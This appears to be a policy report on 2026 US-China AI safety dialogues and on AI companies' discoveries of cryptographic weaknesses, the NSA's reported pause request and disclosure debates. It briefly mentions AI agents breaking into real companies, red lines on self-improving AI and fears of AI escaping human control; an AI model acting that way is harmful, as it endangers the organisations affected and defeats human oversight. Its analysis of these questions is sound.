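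Of the scientists' proposals, the one from London was followed most closely by government action. In April 2026 the scientists asked the United States and China to work together against misuse by non-state groups, and in May Bessent announced a protocol on that subject. But a month is little time for a new idea to pass through two governments, and officials preparing for the summit may already have had it. GCSP argues that governments with very different political systems are independently arriving at the same short list of dangers.

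The incident channel took longer. The scientists proposed incident reporting between national authorities in September 2024, but nothing happened for two years. After AI agents broke into real companies, the governments agreed to the channel within weeks. The scientists may have made the idea familiar, as the Pugwash participants did with black boxes, but the accidents gave officials a reason to act.

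No government has adopted the proposals that would have burdened developers most, such as requiring companies to spend a third of their research budgets on safety or to prove that a model is safe. California's academic advisers also had trouble getting measures adopted when companies resisted them.

Participants may also have carried ideas from the talks into other work. Cuéllar signed the Venice statement about three weeks before Newsom asked him to help lead California's report, and Bengio began work on the EU's code that same autumn. Both men had many other sources for their views, so their involvement shows only that the talks could have influenced the report and the code.

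### The *Qiushi* essay

In mid-November 2026, days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an essay on AI governance. It warned that an "intelligence explosion" might produce AI whose aims conflict with what people expect of it, and that this could endanger humanity's survival. It did not call for slowing AI development. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called the warning the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The post cautions that some may read the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

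The warning resembles what Chinese signatories of the IDAIS statements had said since 2023, and Zeng's appearance in *People's Daily* shows that at least one of them had access to the party press. But Chinese officials had other reasons to worry. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that warnings from Anthropic's researchers had drawn attention in China, where policymakers were already preparing for some of the same risks.

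The party also fears for its own position. China's intelligence chief, Chen Yixin, reportedly warned that AI could threaten the party's hold on power (The News International's *China’s spy chief reveals growing fears over AI’s impact*, 2026). *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA* (Puel, 2026) treats party control as inseparable from China's AI race. The same official language can express both fears. A scientist who calls for "controllable" AI wants people to be able to correct or stop it, while a security official may want AI that never contradicts the party.

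### The sceptics' case and the organisers' reply

Sceptics point out that nobody at these meetings can commit a government or, usually, a company. The head of Zhipu AI signed on to the red line against systems that improve themselves without human approval. By November 2026, according to jacquesthibs, Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training". This would not necessarily cross the red line if people approve each step, but the signature gives outsiders no way to check whether they do.

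The participants are also self-selected. The founders already worried about extreme risks, and prominent doubters such as Yann LeCun signed none of the first four statements. The participants' agreement is therefore weak evidence of what AI researchers in general believe.

Politics limits what even a well-chosen group could achieve. American export controls are meant to hold back China's access to advanced chips, so Chinese officials can easily suspect that safety rules have the same purpose. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists new American curbs on AI chips among the strains on relations after the Shenzhen meeting. Travel is difficult too. None of the five dialogues took place in the United States, which since 2020 has refused visas to some Chinese graduate students and researchers because of their institutions' links to the military.

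Western participants may also wonder whether a Chinese colleague is giving her own opinion or the state's. China Focus adds that in Washington, the people who attend these talks and the people who brief Congress on competition with China belong to largely separate circles.

The organisers mainly reply that the risks are shared, so the leading countries have to understand them together despite their other disagreements. They also present their statements directly to officials, as they did in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. Closeness to the state makes Chinese participants less independent but more useful as messengers, as it did for the Soviet scientists at Pugwash. Former American officials quoted by Chow argue that safety talks give the US government insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities.

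These replies justify holding the talks but do not show that the talks work. China Focus proposes official liaisons between Track 2 participants and the bodies that write technical standards, NIST in the United States and TC260 in China. Standards bodies keep drafts and comments, so a liaison would also leave a record of which proposals came from the scientists.

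## AI findings in cryptography and the security agencies, 2026

In the second half of 2026, three American AI companies found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers, private messages and software updates. Their safety pledges covered testing models for dangerous abilities, but not what to do when a test produced a dangerous discovery. The companies published some results, and outside cryptographers reviewed the most important ones. The companies shared other results privately with the US government, and the National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly asked them to pause the work.

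### The results that the companies published

Most encryption on the internet depends on mathematical problems that are easy to set and, as far as anyone knows, very hard to solve. To break RSA, a system invented in 1977, an attacker has to find the two primes that multiply to give a huge number. A large quantum computer could do this quickly. Nobody has built one yet, but NIST, the US standards agency, published the first standards for "post-quantum" replacements in 2024. Governments have set deadlines for the switch that run to 2035 (Parekh, 2026, *AI’s Math Breakthroughs Knock on Encryption’s Door*).

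In early November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that AI agents guided by human experts had found two weaknesses in RSA with 1,024-bit keys. One weakness bypasses older protections on digital signatures, and the other concerns factoring such keys in bulk. Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (2026) reports that the work took weeks. The announcement was fairly safe because NIST had told federal agencies to stop signing with keys of this length by the end of 2013.

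Anthropic's results, published on 30 November, were more sensitive. They concerned lattices, the regular grids of points on which the main post-quantum standards depend. One of the four papers describes a new attack, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems. According to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026), the proofs are machine-checked.

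The attack is a quantum algorithm that runs in "quasi-polynomial" time on certain lattice problems, which means the number of steps grows much more slowly with problem size than it does for an exponential attack. At the sizes people use, the new attack can still be slower. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new attack takes 2 to the power (log₂ n)³ steps on a problem of size n, and an old one takes 2 to the power 0.3n. At n = 1,024, the new attack needs 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps and the old one about 2³⁰⁷. At n = 16,384, the new attack is faster because it needs 2²⁷⁴⁴ steps and the old one needs about 2⁴⁹¹⁵.

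Anthropic had sent its results to several outside cryptographers on 16 November. As rumours spread online that AI had broken a major code, researchers then formed a group to assess such claims, as Otto (2026) reports in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), published on the same day as the papers, concluded that the new attack needs vastly more computation against NIST's current standards than older attacks, which are already far from practical.

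The group also expected someone to improve the attack soon. It advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards, at the highest security level each application can support, and to combine systems based on different mathematics. It urged NIST to standardise more varied designs, including less efficient ones, so that a single discovery could not undermine them all.

A day later, Keegan Ryan of the security firm Trail of Bits reached the same main conclusion in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026), writing that the algorithms do not break lattice-based cryptography. Anthropic chose who saw the results early, so the review group was not wholly independent of the company, but anyone who doubted the group's verdict could read the papers.

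### The findings that stayed private

On 2 December the NSA told operators of the government's classified and military networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. In a joint statement that day, the NSA, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House cyber office revealed that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. They said the disclosures did not present an "immediate and widespread threat", as Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds*. Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the call to move to post-quantum cryptography.

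The next day, NIST (2026) wrote that it had assessed "the recent research results reported by Anthropic" and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It urged organisations to move to them faster. Soghoian (2026) points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that this assurance appears to concern the published lattice papers. NIST did not say which older systems the private discoveries affected, or whether it had assessed those discoveries.

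Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers had separately found weaknesses "in some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models (Anthropic 2026). The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies said they had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

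By then *The New York Times* had reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) says the agency wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated closely with it. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, adds that Google had also paused. One source in that report said Anthropic had been holding back since October. If so, the pause covered new research but still let Anthropic publish finished work in November.

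The joint statement does not mention a pause, and VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, found it unclear whether every company had complied. He dates the private talks to the summer. He reports that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

On 8 December, the NSA denied that it was slowing AI (Barrett, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, 2026). The agency said it was working with the companies to protect their research and staff from foreign spies. This does not rule out a pause, since the agency could want to stop one line of research without slowing AI in general.

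### Why coordinated disclosure fits badly

Software security already has a norm for dangerous discoveries, called coordinated disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw privately tells the product's maker, then waits to publish the details until the maker has confirmed the flaw and sent users a patch. If the maker stalls, the researcher publishes anyway after a deadline, which for Google's Project Zero team is usually 90 days. When a flaw affects many products, a coordinating body can contact all the makers. The deadline discourages companies from ignoring reports, and publication lets other people check the patch.

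The AI companies followed the first step by reporting privately, but the later steps work only if somebody can write a patch. A weakness in the mathematics of a standard affects every product that implements the standard correctly, from browsers to bank cards. Engineers have to agree on a replacement, build it into products and get both ends of each connection to use it. Owners of devices that cannot be updated have to buy new ones.

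SHA-1, a standard method for making digital fingerprints of files, shows how long it can take to replace a weakened cryptographic method. Xiaoyun Wang and two colleagues announced a theoretical attack on it in 2005. Nobody produced a full practical attack until 2017, and NIST's deadline for phasing out SHA-1 is the end of 2030. Engineers had twelve years of warning before the practical attack, but many still hadn't finished replacing SHA-1 by then. The move to post-quantum cryptography has the advantage that its standards already exist, but most organisations had planned to adopt them over several years.

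Replacing a standard also does not protect messages that somebody has already recorded. In its announcement, quoted by Tsai (2026) in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, the NSA warned that adversaries were collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. An attacker who has stored old messages can keep using a mathematical weakness to decrypt them, whereas a software patch usually fixes a flaw permanently.

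Even a vague warning can reveal part of a discovery. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, compared the wording of the NSA's advisory with its earlier recommendations. The same day, he published his guess about the affected systems in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026). A hostile government's mathematicians can read an advisory just as closely. But engineers need to know which systems to replace first, so the US government's guidance had to include some useful hints.

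Partial disclosure caused other problems. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. Well-connected people also gave the public different impressions of the danger. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, said his firm had received a briefing and told people, "Do not ignore this." Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the advisories and called the matter a strategic priority, not an emergency. Both could be right, but an engineer could not tell from their statements whether to rush a risky upgrade.

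A deadline for publishing the details would help, even if it had to be much more than 90 days away. Anthropic and OpenAI have not announced one. Mid-2027 might be a reasonable time to review the secrecy, since both companies have promised to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by then, several years earlier than planned.

### The NSA's earlier dispute with academics

The NSA had a similar dispute with university researchers almost fifty years earlier. Until the 1970s, governments did nearly all serious work on codes. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a method that let strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. Three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology then developed RSA.

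In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to an engineering society to warn that discussing cryptography research at international meetings might break the law on arms exports. Meyer wrote as a private member, and the agency denied any part in the letter. At a conference that October, Hellman presented his students' papers himself, because Stanford's lawyers thought the university could defend a professor more easily than a student. The next year the government put a secrecy order on a device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, but lifted the order after his university protested.

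Threats had not worked well, so the NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, asked for talks. The American Council on Education, which represents universities, formed a study group of academics and agency representatives. In 1981 the group recommended that authors voluntarily send papers on cryptography to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, which the author could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented, arguing that even voluntary restraints would harm research.

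The NSA objected to few of the papers it saw. But the arrangement worked only if everyone who had a copy of a paper cooperated. In 1989 Xerox held back a paper on new ciphers at the agency's request, but the computer activist John Gilmore obtained a copy and posted it online. The government then relied more on export controls, which it largely gave up around 2000.

The academics of 1981 helped design the limits they accepted, as the molecular biologists at Asilomar had. Those limits applied only to publication, so the academics could continue their research while the NSA read a draft. The reported pause of 2026 stops the research itself, and neither the NSA nor the companies involved university cryptographers in designing it.

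The agency's bargaining position is also stronger now. In 1981 a mathematician needed little more than paper and a library, and constitutional free speech protections made censorship difficult. In 2026 the most powerful tools for this work belong to a few companies that want good relations with the government. One of these companies can withdraw help from all its academic customers at once, without an official having to go to court.

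On 8 December, Anthropic prohibited customers from using its Claude models to find new ways of breaking widely used cryptography, according to *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (Grubbs, 2026). The rule covers all customers, including security specialists it has vetted. Anthropic expects the rule to affect less than 0.006% of sessions on its Opus model, but acknowledges that its filters may block legitimate work, including the design of new cryptography. That percentage is a poor measure of the harm to research, because cryptographers are a tiny share of customers and the rule could still block much of their work.

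### Who should control the research

The NSA is considering a tighter version of the small-group approach. Reuters' sources said it had proposed security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptographic work, a first look at important findings, and limits on what commercial users can do. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or which agency would enforce them.

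The case for a small group is that each additional person with access makes a leak or theft more likely, and neither could be repaired quickly. The AI companies scored low on model weight security under the 2023 pledges, which gives some reason for concern. The NSA also employs many of the country's best codebreakers, who can judge whether an attack is practical.

Secrecy works only while rivals cannot make the same discovery. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses separately, so a third company could probably do so too. One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models were 90 days behind American ones, and said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months. If those estimates are roughly right, secrecy may allow only months for a migration that will take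 years, though that time would still be valuable for the most exposed systems.

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, wants companies to disclose discoveries carefully and continue the research (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). She accepts that a finding may have to stay private while people assess it and prepare defences. But she argues that cryptographers trust a system because it has survived attacks, so slowing research leaves people relying on systems that nobody has tested properly. Her article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

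Daniel Castro of ITIF, a Washington think tank that generally favours light regulation, makes a similar case in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (2026). He warns that limits on finding weaknesses could leave Americans more exposed to attack. Both arguments are strongest for research on the post-quantum standards, because the whole world will soon depend on them. Anthropic's new rule also covers attacks on those standards.

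Anthropic and OpenAI's position in this debate is unclear. In their joint statement, they cited Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries, and in the same paragraph they announced new limits on their models. The most likely explanation is that they disagreed with part of what the government wanted and did not want to say so openly.

Some company heads would leave the decision to public bodies. Sam Altman of OpenAI said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how companies conduct such work and "who sees what when". Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, went further on 8 December, suggesting that governments and national laboratories might keep some dangerous capabilities for themselves, including the ability to break encryption. Public bodies answer to elected politicians, at least in principle, and are not under short-term pressure to sell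 models.

Choosing the public body is difficult because the NSA, which protects American codes, also breaks foreign ones and can gain from a weakness that stays secret. It has lost cryptographers' trust before. In 2014 NIST withdrew a standard for generating random numbers after leaked documents suggested that the NSA had planted a back door in it. Soghoian wants NIST to speak for the government on the new findings. NIST would be a better choice for public advice because it has no spying operations to protect, though it would still need the NSA's help to judge the attacks.

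### Who was consulted and what outsiders can check

| | Lattice papers | Private findings |
|---|---|---|
| Who saw or heard of them early | Several outside cryptographers | US officials and at least one other company, Cloudflare |
| What is public | Four papers with machine-checked proofs | The existence of mathematical weaknesses in some current systems |
| Who has publicly assessed the danger | The review group, Trail of Bits and NIST | US and British officials and the companies themselves |
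| Whether outsiders can check the assessment | Yes | No |

According to VandeHei, the companies took the private findings to the NSA and to the Commerce Department's testing centre. The centre belongs to NIST, so at least part of NIST knew something. Soghoian understands that the people who were briefed have promised secrecy and risk losing access to information if they speak. Outside engineers such as Valsorda had to work from public hints. Companies and officials settled the procedure before outsiders knew it existed, as they did with the secret US programme for testing new models.

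Reviery's *What OpenAI and Anthropic’s cryptography statement says, and doesn’t* (2026) goes through the joint statement sentence by sentence, separating claims readers can check from those they must take on trust. It criticizes the companies for revealing who found the weaknesses but almost nothing about the weaknesses themselves. For example, the companies say they reported the weaknesses "promptly" but are withholding the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders can't tell how long they waited. The promised migration will be easier to check, because anyone can test which kind of encryption a company's public website offers.

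The review group could also help with the private findings. If the companies let a few members read them under a confidentiality agreement, those members could say publicly how serious the weaknesses were without describing them. The NSA's proposed clearances would make this harder, because many leading cryptographers are not American. One of Reuters' sources said some of them could even lose access to their own work if the government classified it.
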